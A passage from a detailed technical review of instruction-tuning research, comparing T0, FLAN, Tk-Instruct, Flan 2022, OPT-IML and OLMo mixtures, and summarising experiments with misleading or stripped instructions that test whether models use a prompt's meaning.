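| CommitmentBank | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 | 70.1 | 64.1 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| COPA | 50.0 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| StoryCloze | 50.0 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 56.4 |
| Winogrande | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| WSC | 50.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 61.5 | – |
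| WiC | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 56.6 | – |

T0 equalled or beat GPT-3 on 9 of these 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. On RTE, for example, its median was 81.2% and GPT-3 scored 63.5%. The exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande.

OpenAI had published only one prompt per dataset, so the T0 team ran ten RTE prompts on GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI's own prompt scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, barely above guessing. GPT-3's published scores therefore probably reflect unusually good prompts, and with ordinary wording T0's lead might well be larger. (OpenAI did not say exactly which model the service ran.)

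T0's advantage over its baseline, T5+LM, is harder to interpret. T5+LM scored close to guessing on most datasets, so nearly all of T0's success seems to come from fine-tuning, but T5+LM may have had relevant knowledge that a zero-shot prompt did not bring out. Its 48.9% on StoryCloze is suspiciously low, because choosing a story's ending suits a model trained to predict text, and LaMDA-PT scored 79.5% and GPT-3 83.2% before any fine-tuning. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, also found that encoder-decoder models did badly zero-shot before fine-tuning, and suggest that the prompting may be at fault rather than the models' capability.

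The experiment shows that explicit training on tasks can produce zero-shot generalisation in a model that had shown very little of it before. T0's scores don't settle whether GPT-3's own ability came from tasks hidden in its pre-training text.

The T0 team also searched the pre-training text for 16-token strings from the test items. They found matches for 0.6% of the hypotheses (the statements the model judges) in ANLI and 5.2% of those in RTE, too few to explain the gains. HellaSwag had matches for 9.1% of its items, but T0 did badly on it.

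The team also tested the models on 14 language tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult and unusual tasks contributed by many researchers. These included logic puzzles and the detection of common misconceptions. The team report beating Google's baseline language models on 13 of the 14, but they count the best of T0, T0+ and T0++ on each task, which is more generous than testing T0 alone. T0 improved on T5+LM on all 14, though by less than two points on four of them.

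Compared with FLAN, T0 did better on CommitmentBank and RTE, about the same on COPA and StoryCloze, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande. T0's mean score on CommitmentBank was six points higher than FLAN's, a difference of three or four items on a test set of 56. Overall, T0 came close to FLAN, which is more than ten times its size.

T0 did worst relative to FLAN on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage. Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are redundant in such tasks, and they had tested FLAN on HellaSwag without them. When Sanh and colleagues tested T0 without instructions, its median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, slightly above FLAN's. Removing the instructions made little difference on Winogrande.

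T0's weights were identical in both HellaSwag tests, so the 24-point difference came from the prompt. The model did much worse with an instruction than without one, which does not fit well with the idea that this training teaches instruction following in general. The team report no matching score for T5+LM, so fine-tuning may have contributed little to the 57.93%.

### More prompts and more datasets

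To test the effect of varied wording, the team trained versions of T0 with different numbers of prompts per dataset. One version used a single randomly chosen prompt for each dataset. Another used all the prompts for each dataset's original task, an average of 5.7. T0 itself averages 8.03 because it also includes prompts that change the task. The averages below are calculated from the published medians.

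| Prompts per dataset | Average of the 11 medians | Average without CommitmentBank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (T5+LM) | 43.2 | 44.2 |
| 1 | 57.3 | 57.9 |
| 5.7 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| 8.03 (T0) | 62.5 | 60.9 |

The first prompt accounted for almost three quarters of the improvement. Going from 1 to 5.7 prompts raised the median on eight datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on seven. Adding the task-changing prompts raised the median on eight datasets according to the full results, or nine according to the text, and narrowed the spread on eight. This last step tests more than wording, because a prompt for generating a question instead of an answer gives the model a new task with a different kind of target.

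The step from zero to one is also ambiguous. The model with zero prompts had no multitask training at all, so the comparison combines the effect of training on 39 datasets with the effect of phrasing them as instructions. The T0 team did not train a version on bare inputs and targets, as the FLAN team did. This fits their decision not to explain why prompts help. They claim only that prompts are a natural format for multitask training and that, in practice, the format supports generalisation. (Whether models use the meaning of a prompt is something that later experiments tested by corrupting the instructions.)

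The team then varied the number of training datasets, comparing T0, T0+ and T0++, which were trained on 39, 49 and 55. They tested all three on inference, the only one of the four held-out task types that none of the models had trained on. Going from 39 to 49 datasets raised the median slightly on two rounds of ANLI but lowered it on the other three inference datasets, including from 81.2% to 65.0% on RTE. Going from 49 to 55 raised it on all five. The average of the five medians went from 57.3 to 52.9 and then to 61.9. Sanh and colleagues write that the median rose on all five datasets at each step, but their full results show this only for the second step.

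Adding more datasets did not reliably help, and the choice of datasets may matter. The ten that T0+ added were nearly all question-answering datasets of kinds already in the mixture. The six that T0++ added include BoolQ, and FLAN's prompts for BoolQ and RTE were very similar, so T0++ may have recovered because it trained on something close to the test. Adding datasets also did little to reduce sensitivity to wording. The spread across prompts narrowed on one inference dataset from T0 to T0+ and on two from T0+ to T0++.

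### Do smaller models gain?

The FLAN team found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks. The T0 team found a clear benefit at 11 billion parameters and reported one at 3 billion, though the smaller model's results were mixed. T0 (3B) did much better than chance on RTE, COPA and StoryCloze but stayed within three points of chance on ANLI, HellaSwag, Winogrande and WiC. It never scored more than half a point below the untuned 11-billion-parameter baseline, so there is no sign of the damage seen in FLAN's small models.

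Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's encoder-decoder design and masked pre-training explain this. In an encoder, every input token can draw on every other. In a decoder like FLAN's, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if a question comes after a passage, the model processes the passage without information about the question.

Members of BigScience, including some of the T0 team, tested this idea the following year. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pre-trained models with six combinations of architecture and objective, each on 168 billion tokens. The decoders had about 5 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, but both needed similar amounts of computation because each half of an encoder-decoder processes only part of the text. They then fine-tuned the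 models on T0's datasets and prompts.

Before fine-tuning, ordinary decoders trained on next-token prediction generalised best. After fine-tuning, the best models were those pre-trained with masking in which every input token could attend to the whole input. The team also converted an ordinary decoder to this kind of attention and continued its pre-training with masking. The converted model came second after fine-tuning.

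These results help explain why T0 did so well for its size. We can infer less from them about FLAN's small models, because a model can rank low among tuned models and still improve on its own untuned version.

The study by Zhang and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the architecture from that of masked pre-training. They trained encoder-decoders and decoders of 150 million to 8 billion parameters without masked pre-training, then tuned both on a later FLAN collection of more than 1,800 tasks. The encoder-decoders did far worse than the decoders in zero-shot tests before tuning, but about as well afterwards at all sizes. The decoders also improved significantly when the team let each input token draw on the whole input during fine-tuning. A separate encoder is therefore probably not essential, and access to the whole input seems to matter more. T0's masked pre-training may also have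 helped.

Overtraining may also have contributed to the losses in FLAN's small models, but T0 improved after a run about a hundred times longer. That makes overtraining a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the T0 team could select an earlier checkpoint, while the FLAN team always used the last one.

### Does more varied wording help?

Wei and colleagues found that using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference. The T0 team think their prompts helped because they varied more in length and style. FLAN's instructions were typically a single sentence, whereas one T0 prompt for finding duplicate questions is written as a message from a Quora administrator who can merge two posts if they contain the same question and wants to know whether to do so.

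The disagreement is smaller than it seems. T0's average rose by about five points with prompts beyond the first, or three without CommitmentBank, and some of that gain came from prompts that changed the task. The single-prompt model also depended on one random choice of prompts, and another choice might have scored higher or lower. Model size could explain some of the remaining difference. If a 137-billion-parameter model does not easily overfit to one wording, as the FLAN team suggest, it has less to gain from additional wordings than an 11-billion-parameter model.

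A direct test would train the same model on both sets of templates. Sanh and colleagues left this to future work. Bach and colleagues also left open how prompt variety affects robustness, and hoped their collection would help others find out.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

The team scored T0 by rank classification on all 11 main datasets, so T0 never had to produce an answer in the right form or stop at the right point. Its gains are therefore better evidence that it can choose correctly than some of FLAN's gains, which partly reflected learning what kind of text to write. But the main results don't show how T0 would respond to an open-ended request, or at what length.

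The team tried one test, LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the next word of a passage itself. T0 got 18.7% right, compared with 6.2% for T5+LM and 72.5% for a GPT-3 model of similar size. T0's score rose to 40.5% with a fill-in-the-blank prompt and the version of the dataset that OpenAI had used. The team left LAMBADA out of the main evaluation because it differs from the other sentence-completion tasks and because GPT-3 had probably trained on many of the test passages.

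An appendix on bias includes four one-word answers from T0++. The model answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. It completed a sentence about a man's job with "Architect" and one about a woman's job with "Nanny". None of the prompts asked for a one-word answer, but the answers are about as short as many of the targets in T0++'s training data. The team chose these examples for their content, and four outputs are too few to establish a typical length.

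## Experiments with larger task collections

T0's results left it unclear whether adding datasets helps. In 2022, three teams trained models on far larger collections of hundreds or thousands of tasks. One dataset can supply several tasks, such as answering its questions and rewriting them, so comparing a collection of 1,600 tasks with FLAN's 62 datasets exaggerates the difference in breadth.

### Longer instructions and written answers

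In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages with the help of 88 contributors. Each task has a definition, and most also have examples of right and wrong answers. The definitions average 57 words, compared with about 8 for a FLAN instruction. The team fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 English tasks to produce Tk-Instruct.

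Tk-Instruct was tested on 119 English tasks from categories kept out of training. It had to write its own answers, whereas T0 in its main tests only had to choose among listed ones. The table reports ROUGE-L, which, like ROUGE-1, measures overlap with a reference answer but also takes account of word order. Every prompt contained the task definition and two solved examples, so this was not a zero-shot test.

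| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a solved example | – | 28.5 |
| T5+LM | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

T0 scored barely above its base model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their prompts differ too much in style from T0's training prompts. If so, T0 had learned to follow instructions written in a particular style, which is a narrower ability than its results on its own test prompts suggested.

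Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT is weak evidence about which is the better assistant. Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly this format. The collection's reference answers are also mostly short, as the team acknowledge, so a fuller answer from InstructGPT would tend to lose points for its extra words. Crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's outputs at least as good as the reference answers in 77% of cases, so the metric alone doesn't explain the high score, but they were judging the same narrow tasks.

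The team also varied the training prompts for a 3-billion-parameter model. When the test prompt contained only a definition, a model trained on definitions scored 45.0 and one trained on pairs of solved examples scored 22.4. When the test prompt contained only two examples, the definition-trained model scored 36.4 and the example-trained model scored 49.3. Each model had learned to use the kind of guidance in its training prompts, and a model trained on both kinds together performed well with either.

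### Flan 2022 and OPT-IML

Chung and colleagues at Google merged FLAN, T0's datasets and Super-NaturalInstructions with some dialogue and programming data. They added nine chain-of-thought datasets, whose answers write out the reasoning before giving the result. The merged collection, Flan 2022, has 1,836 tasks, and they used it to tune T5 and PaLM, a decoder with up to 540 billion parameters. Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt, according to The Decoder's news report *Fine-tuning with instructions*.

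At Meta, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, combined eight collections into 1,991 tasks and used about 1,500 of them for training. They tuned OPT, an open decoder that performs much like GPT-3, at 30 and 175 billion parameters. On 14 standard tasks, the larger model's zero-shot average rose from 61.4% to 68.2%. With 32 solved examples in the prompt, it rose only from 69.9% to 70.3%. Scores on some tasks rose or fell sharply, but on average tuning added little when the prompt already contained examples, much as on several of FLAN's tasks.

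The choice of prompt mattered just as much. On StoryCloze, a test of choosing a story's ending, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% before tuning and 83.3% after it when Iyer and colleagues used a prompt adapted from OpenAI's work on GPT-3. Averaged over a range of prompts from the T0 team's collection, the scores were 57.0% and 95.0%. The measured gain from instruction tuning was therefore either 0.4 or 38 points, depending on the prompts. Iyer and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more robust to ordinary wording, which matters less with OpenAI's highly refined prompts. The tuned model probably gained something else too, since 95.0% is well above 83.3%.

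More tasks did not by themselves produce a better model. On the T0 team's test tasks, OPT-IML with 175 billion parameters averaged 53.2 zero-shot, while a version of T0 with a sixteenth of the parameters and far fewer training tasks averaged 53.8. With five examples in the prompt, OPT-IML led by 55.6 to 47.8. Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters also scored slightly higher than the same OPT-IML model on zero-shot MMLU, at 50.3% to 49.1%. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, estimate that Flan 2022 contains 94% of OPT-IML's tasks, so the range of tasks can hardly explain the MMLU result. They think differences in templates and prompt formats matter more, though the two models also differ in architecture and pre-training.

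### Where the gains level off

The Decoder reports that Chung and colleagues found a large improvement between no fine-tuning and fine-tuning on 282 tasks, and only a small further one at 1,836. Other results seem to contradict this. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on random selections of tasks, from 8 up to the full collection. MMLU scores rose log-linearly, or by roughly the same amount each time the number of tasks doubled:

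$$s(n) \approx a + b\,\log_2 n$$

Here $s(n)$ is the score after training on $n$ tasks, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model. Only the smallest model's score peaked before the end. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with up to 757 tasks.

A log-linear trend looks flatter as the collection grows, but it still predicts a noticeable improvement from 282 tasks to 1,836. That increase is 2.7 doublings, compared with 5.1 from 8 tasks to 282.

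The more likely explanation is the kind of task that Chung and colleagues added. Their last step, from 282 to 1,836 tasks, added 1,554. Longpre and colleagues count 1,556 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions in Flan 2022, so this step seems to have added little apart from that collection, whose prompts share a uniform format. A larger random selection, by contrast, adds tasks from every source.

Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from an equally weighted mixture. The MMLU score fell from 47.3% to 46.8% without Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplies most of the tasks. It fell to 45.7% without the original FLAN datasets and to 44.7% without those found only in T0's collection. A 3-billion-parameter T5 trained only on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 35.6%, below the 41.4% of one trained on FLAN's 62 datasets.

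The effect of adding tasks also depends on whether the model is tested on tasks it was trained on. Iyer and colleagues trained on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks and saw the largest gains on unseen tasks, both in new categories and in familiar ones. Scores on the tasks in every training set did not change. In the T5 experiments, scores on trained tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. Adding examples of the same task stopped helping much sooner, as Wang and colleagues found no further benefit beyond 64 per task.

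There is no fixed number of tasks at which gains stop. A few hundred varied tasks provide most of the benefit, and adding a thousand more in a single format helps little.

### Prompts with and without examples

Longpre and colleagues removed parts of the Flan 2022 recipe one at a time and compared the results with other collections, using the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model throughout. The last two columns give scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, with prompts that call for written reasoning. All scores are percentages.

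| Training data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Hard tasks with reasoning, zero-shot | Hard tasks with reasoning, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 | 33.9 | 35.2 |
| without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 18.6 | 23.3 |
| without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 | 46.9 | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| without balanced sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
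| Original FLAN | 41.4 | 34.8 | 26.0 | 26.9 |
| T0's prompt collection | 46.1 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 26.1 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 | 8.0 | 12.5 |

Including few-shot prompts in training added almost 14 points to few-shot MMLU and 3 points to zero-shot MMLU. In a separate test, making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot improved zero-shot scores. Longpre and colleagues conclude that training on mixed prompts helps in every setting, but their results include exceptions. For example, the zero-shot score on a group of chain-of-thought datasets was 38.9 without few-shot prompts in training and 35.8 with them. The effect on zero-shot performance is smaller and less consistent than the gain in few-shot performance.

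Reversed tasks made a larger difference to zero-shot MMLU than either few-shot prompts or chain-of-thought data. T0 had also improved when Sanh and colleagues added prompts that changed the task. Both results suggest that asking for different kinds of output from the same material helps.

In OPT-IML's experiments with few-shot prompts, Iyer and colleagues added up to five solved examples to some training items. The model became worse at several tasks that required written answers, though it improved on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. They suspected that the model relied too heavily on the marker separating the examples, because changing the marker at test time greatly reduced the problem. Longpre and colleagues had varied the spacing and separators in their training prompts, which may explain why they saw no such harm, although it would not have shown up on MMLU.

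### Reasoning chains, conversation and bare answers

In an ordinary task dataset, the target for an arithmetic problem is a number followed by the end-of-sequence token. Training on such targets makes the model more likely to start with the number and less likely to start with anything else, including an explanation. If no training prompt asks for reasoning, nothing in the loss preserves the model's ability to give it on request. Chain-of-thought examples train the model to write out its reasoning when the prompt calls for it.

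The results above fit this account. Removing chain-of-thought data lowered scores on the hard tasks from 33.9% to 18.2% zero-shot and from 35.2% to 12.0% few-shot. The size of the effect is uncertain, because removing reversed tasks lowered the scores by about as much, and a model trained only on the original FLAN datasets did better than one trained on Flan 2022 without chain-of-thought data.

OPT-IML provides more direct evidence about the form of the answers. When Iyer and colleagues trained with solved examples in the prompt and computed the loss only on the final answer, the few-shot score on reasoning tasks fell from 18.3 to 3.3. The model tended to give short answers even when the examples in the prompt contained full chains of reasoning. When the loss also covered the examples, so that the model was trained to write them too, the score was 20.7. In a separate experiment, they replaced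 1% of the ordinary training mixture with reasoning data, and the average score on two unseen reasoning datasets rose from 12.2 to 31.6. These scores measure overlap with reference explanations, so they are better evidence that the model now wrote explanations than that its conclusions were right.

So little data is unlikely to have taught the model to reason from scratch. It probably restored access to an ability the base model already had, or at least to the usual form of that ability. The short answers after few-shot training also suggest this, because just changing the separator could largely undo the damage.

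Adding dialogue also lowered benchmark scores. When Iyer and colleagues made dialogues 0.5% of the mixture, partly to make the model more conversational, the zero-shot average fell from 46.0 to 44.8. The largest losses were on word analogies and stereotype detection. These tasks often required a single word or short phrase in a fixed format, and the model no longer kept to that format. The team recognised this as weaker instruction following and left dialogue out of the final model. That was reasonable for a model meant to do well on task benchmarks, but it also removed the data most like an assistant's work.

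The Flan 2022 mixture is skewed the same way for a different reason. Longpre and colleagues used MMLU to rank their data sources before setting the weights. Removing dialogue data lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points, but MMLU doesn't measure how well a model converses. Because they ranked the sources with MMLU, it was also not a fully independent test of the finished mixture.

### Small models gain after all

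The FLAN team had found that instruction tuning harmed their models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but later studies don't support a general limit at that size. The Decoder reports that Chung and colleagues found improvements in T5 and PaLM models at every size they tested, from 80 million to 540 billion parameters. PaLM is a decoder like FLAN, and its smallest version has 8 billion parameters. The new recipe had many more tasks and mixed prompts, and PaLM was pre-trained differently, so it is unclear which change explains the different result. These studies also don't show what happens to decoders with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

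Wei and colleagues suggested that many tasks can use up a small model's capacity. There is some evidence for this at a much smaller scale. The smallest T5 was the only one whose MMLU score peaked before it had trained on all 1,836 tasks, and smaller models lost more of their performance on the tasks they were trained on as the collection grew. In other cases, training on more tasks made up for a model's smaller size. Wang and colleagues found that T5-Large trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, nearly matching the 48.4 of a model about four times its size trained on 128 tasks.

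### Task collections in recent open models

Since InstructGPT, developers have added more rounds of training, more methods and synthetic data. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, notes that most developers say little about their training data. The best evidence on FLAN's current use therefore comes from the few that publish their data, especially the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models.

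OLMo 2 used FLAN in mid-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, reproduces the composition of the mid-training mixtures. The FLAN portion contains 17.0 billion tokens. The 50-billion-token mixture includes half of it (16.6% of the mixture), the 100-billion-token mixture includes all of it (16.7%), and the 300-billion-token mixture includes two full copies (11.3%). Even the smallest of these amounts is about 35 times as much text as was used to fine-tune the original FLAN model.

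*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, says the general part of the mixture was meant to improve performance across a set of development benchmarks. With mid-training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 62.9. One of the largest gains was 20 points on DROP, which tests reading comprehension with arithmetic. FLAN was only one of several sources, so these figures don't show how much it contributed.

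In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller role for FLAN than in the previous generation. It supplies 5.0% of about 100 billion mid-training tokens, and the fine-tuning data from Tulu 3 supplies another 1.1%. The team say they included instruction data to prepare the model for later instruction tuning, and kept FLAN because it improved question answering in small-scale tests. Three sets of synthetic questions and answers make up 13.9% of the mixture. For one of them, a language model wrote questions about Wikipedia passages under rules inspired by the directions given to human annotators of earlier task datasets.

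Some of FLAN's apparent value may come from the benchmark data it contains. Ettinger and colleagues searched their mid-training data for benchmark items and found many in FLAN, sometimes complete test or validation sets inside templates. They removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples from FLAN and other sources, and the model's DROP score fell substantially. They note that the examples may have allowed memorisation or simply provided useful practice on the same kind of question. They began removing benchmark items only in the last round of trial mixtures, so earlier tests of individual datasets may have overstated what FLAN adds.

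In a more recent test of breadth, the same team trained one version on a mixture weighted towards web text, question answering and instructions, without mathematics, code or reasoning traces. It scored 72.5 on tests of written question answering and 27.5 on mathematics, compared with 73.1 and 57.3 for the final mixture. A version trained without question-answering and instruction data scored 65.9 on the question-answering tests. Some data of this kind is clearly useful, but its value levels off here too, and adding more leaves less room for data that teaches other skills.

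In another comparison, removing all the instruction data and reasoning traces from a trial mixture lowered the average base-model score from 50.7 to 48.8, with the largest loss in mathematics. This suggests that the drop came more from removing the reasoning traces than from removing FLAN. The scores also cover benchmark tasks rather than conversation. In the Olmo 3 recipe, the stated benefit of FLAN is better question answering. The goals of the separate datasets used after mid-training include general conversation and precise instruction following.

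## Experiments that corrupt or replace the instructions

FLAN, T0 and the larger collections improved scores on unseen tasks, but a better score doesn't show that a model used the instruction's meaning. Instructions also contain cues about the form of the answer, such as a question mark or a list of options. Several groups have tried to separate the effects of meaning and cues by giving models irrelevant, misleading, shortened or reworded instructions.

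### Reading the instruction or learning the answer format

The reading explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to identify the task from the wording of the instruction. The format explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model which answers are possible and how to write them, and that the wording matters little.

Training on task datasets may not require much reading, because the input often gives the task away. Let $x$ be the input text, $I$ the instruction and $y$ the target. If each kind of input appears with only one task in the training data, then $x$ largely determines $I$, and

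$$p(y \mid x, I) \approx p(y \mid x)$$

A model that ignores $I$ then has almost the same loss as one that uses it. Reversed tasks are an exception because they pair the same material with different requests. That may be one reason adding them helped T0 and Flan 2022.

The reading explanation would be weaker if a model gave the same answers when given an instruction for a different task, or if training without meaningful instructions produced an equally good model. The format explanation would be weaker if answers changed with the instruction's meaning while the permitted answers stayed the same. Scores well above guessing would also count against it, because a model can't identify the right answer from a list of permitted answers alone.

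An item in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) shows how the predictions differ. The premise is that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second sentence is "A female rabbit is called a buck".

| Question about the two sentences | If the model reads the question | If it has learned only the format |
|---|---|---|
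| Does the second follow from the first? | No | Yes or no |
| Do they have lots of similar words? | Yes | The same answer as above |

If researchers score the answer to the second question as an inference answer, a model that follows the instruction is marked wrong. A high inference score under a misleading instruction therefore suggests that the model ignored the instruction.

### T0 with irrelevant and misleading prompts

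Albert Webson, one of T0's developers, ran the best-known tests of this kind with Ellie Pavlick. For *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), they wrote over 30 templates for natural language inference, a task that no version of T0 was trained on. The table gives zero-shot percentage accuracy on RTE with yes-or-no answers, averaged here from their scores for individual templates.

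| Kind of template | Example of the added text | T0 (3B) | T0 (11B) | T0++ (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that | 65.7 | 75.7 | 82.4 |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as | 65.3 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
| Extremely misleading | Is this French? | 64.8 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes | 60.5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| None | – | 62.3 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

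(The two T0++ scores without added text match those of T0 (3B) to four decimal places, which may be a copying error.)

The 3-billion-parameter model did about as well with misleading instructions as with correct ones. Webson and Pavlick also stress that T0++ scored 77.6% when prompted to judge whether the text was grammatical and 77.3% when prompted to judge whether the hypothesis was justified. All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

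The averages for the larger models suggest some sensitivity to what the instructions mean, though in T0++ it seems patchy. T0++ did 19 points better with correct instructions than with extremely misleading ones, and it scored within two points of 50% with three of the five irrelevant templates. Asked whether the text was French, it scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% it would get by correctly answering "no" each time.

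The T0++ result is also a problem for the simplest form of the format explanation. A model that had learned only to answer "yes" or "no" would score about 50% on RTE, so T0++'s score of 77.6% with the grammar question means that it was judging something close to inference without being instructed to. The format explanation therefore needs the further assumption that the model guesses the task from the input.

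Webson and Pavlick then trained models on 4 to 256 labelled examples with each template. After 16 examples, T0 (11B) had a median score of 79.4% with instructive templates, 79.1% with irrelevant ones and 74.0% with extremely misleading ones. GPT-3, given 16 examples in its prompt, also showed no practical difference between these categories. These results are weaker evidence than the zero-shot ones, because labelled examples reveal the task. In a small pilot by Webson, Loo and colleagues, a person who was told to judge paraphrases but graded on inference soon switched to inference.

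The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. For ALBERT, a model with 235 million parameters, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered the median by 22.2 points after 32 examples. T0 (3B) learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a correct question answered with "cat" or "dog". But the prompts did not define "cat" and "dog" as answers, so this result is stronger evidence of reliance on familiar answer words than of a failure to understand the prompts.

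Webson and Pavlick considered two objections. One is that the models may be bad at inference, so no instruction would help. This applies mainly to untuned models in zero-shot tests, where they scored barely above chance. The other is that the models may ignore prompts altogether, but scores varied between templates, which would not happen if the prompts had no effect.

### The same prompts given to people

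The original argument assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this on 504 online workers, each of whom saw one test item before some control questions. With an irrelevant remark about English inflections between the two sentences, people got 79% of the inference items right. T0++ and Flan-T5 got 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. Like the models, people fall back on inference when the prompt gives them no other task, so success with irrelevant prompts is poor evidence that a model can't understand instructions.

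People did respond differently from most of the models when the instructions were misleading. The team chose items on which the instruction and the inference task had opposite answers, like the rabbit item. People mostly followed the instruction, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference anyway. When asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0 on inference, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, and T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1. Each misleading instruction had only five items, so 0.6 is three answers out of five.

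GPT-4 came closest to the human pattern overall, though its results varied widely between instructions. The team could not tell whether the model's size, fine-tuning data or preference training was responsible, because OpenAI had published so little about it. The version they tested dates from June 2023, so its lapses are weak evidence about the limits of later models.

### Training without meaningful instructions

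Misleading test prompts show how a finished model behaves. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered the training prompts to study what fine-tuning teaches. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, using full definitions, simplified definitions or none. A simplified definition listed only the labels for a classification task and was empty for tasks that required written answers.

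Models trained and tested with simplified definitions did almost as well as those given full ones. Kung and Peng got similar results with two other models. On classification, LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, scored 59.2% with full definitions and 56.6% with simplified ones. A 3-billion-parameter version of T0 scored 61.9 with its original prompts and 60.7 with simplified ones.

However, the T5 prompts also contained two solved examples, and the LLaMA prompts contained one. The examples could identify the task when the definition did not, so these comparisons show that definitions add little when the prompt already includes examples. The T0 result avoids this problem because T0's prompts have no solved examples.

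In a second experiment, Kung and Peng replaced the solved example in the training prompts with one whose answer was wrong but in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, the model trained on these prompts did almost as well as one trained with correct examples. With 200 items, the model trained with correct examples did slightly better. Wrong examples in the test prompt lowered every model's scores, especially on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". The tuned models therefore used the content of examples at test time, even when they had been trained with wrong ones.

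Kung and Peng also measured how much a model could gain from format alone. On classification tasks, untuned T5 gave one of the permitted labels 27% of the time and was right 12.8% of the time. With just one training item per task, these figures rose to 97% and 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scores 42.6%. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so format alone could have supplied about three quarters of the total gain:

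$$\frac{42.6 - 12.8}{52 - 12.8} \approx 0.76$$

The remaining nine points could come from the definitions, the solved examples or a better grasp of such tasks in general.

Format also helps explain why T0 scored barely above its base model on this benchmark. T0 could often choose the right answer but didn't write it as one of the permitted labels, which it gave only 65% of the time. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, its classification score rose from 34.0% to 51.3%.

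Kung and Peng accept that definitions help, as the FLAN ablation had suggested, but they attribute the benefit to information about the possible answers.

### Which parts of a definition matter

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, removed one kind of content at a time from the same task definitions and retrained three models. Every prompt kept two solved examples. The scores are ROUGE-L on tasks left out of training.

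| Definition in training and testing | BART (0.4B) | T5 (0.8B) | T5 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| None | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Words in random order | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Without label information | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Without description of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Task category, domain and labels only | 40.5 | 46.8 | 53.2 |

Removing all label information was as harmful as removing the whole definition. Label information includes what each label means as well as the list of labels, so this result alone doesn't establish the format explanation. On classification tasks whose labels had appeared in training, removing the list made no difference, while removing the meanings lowered scores by 13.2 points. The model had already learned the format of those answers, so the meanings must have helped in some other way.

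In the last row, a short form giving the task's category, domain and labels worked about as well as a full definition, even for the largest model. This result is harder to interpret because, although full sentences were evidently unnecessary, a model would still have to use the meaning of the category name, as with the labels in FLAN's ablation.

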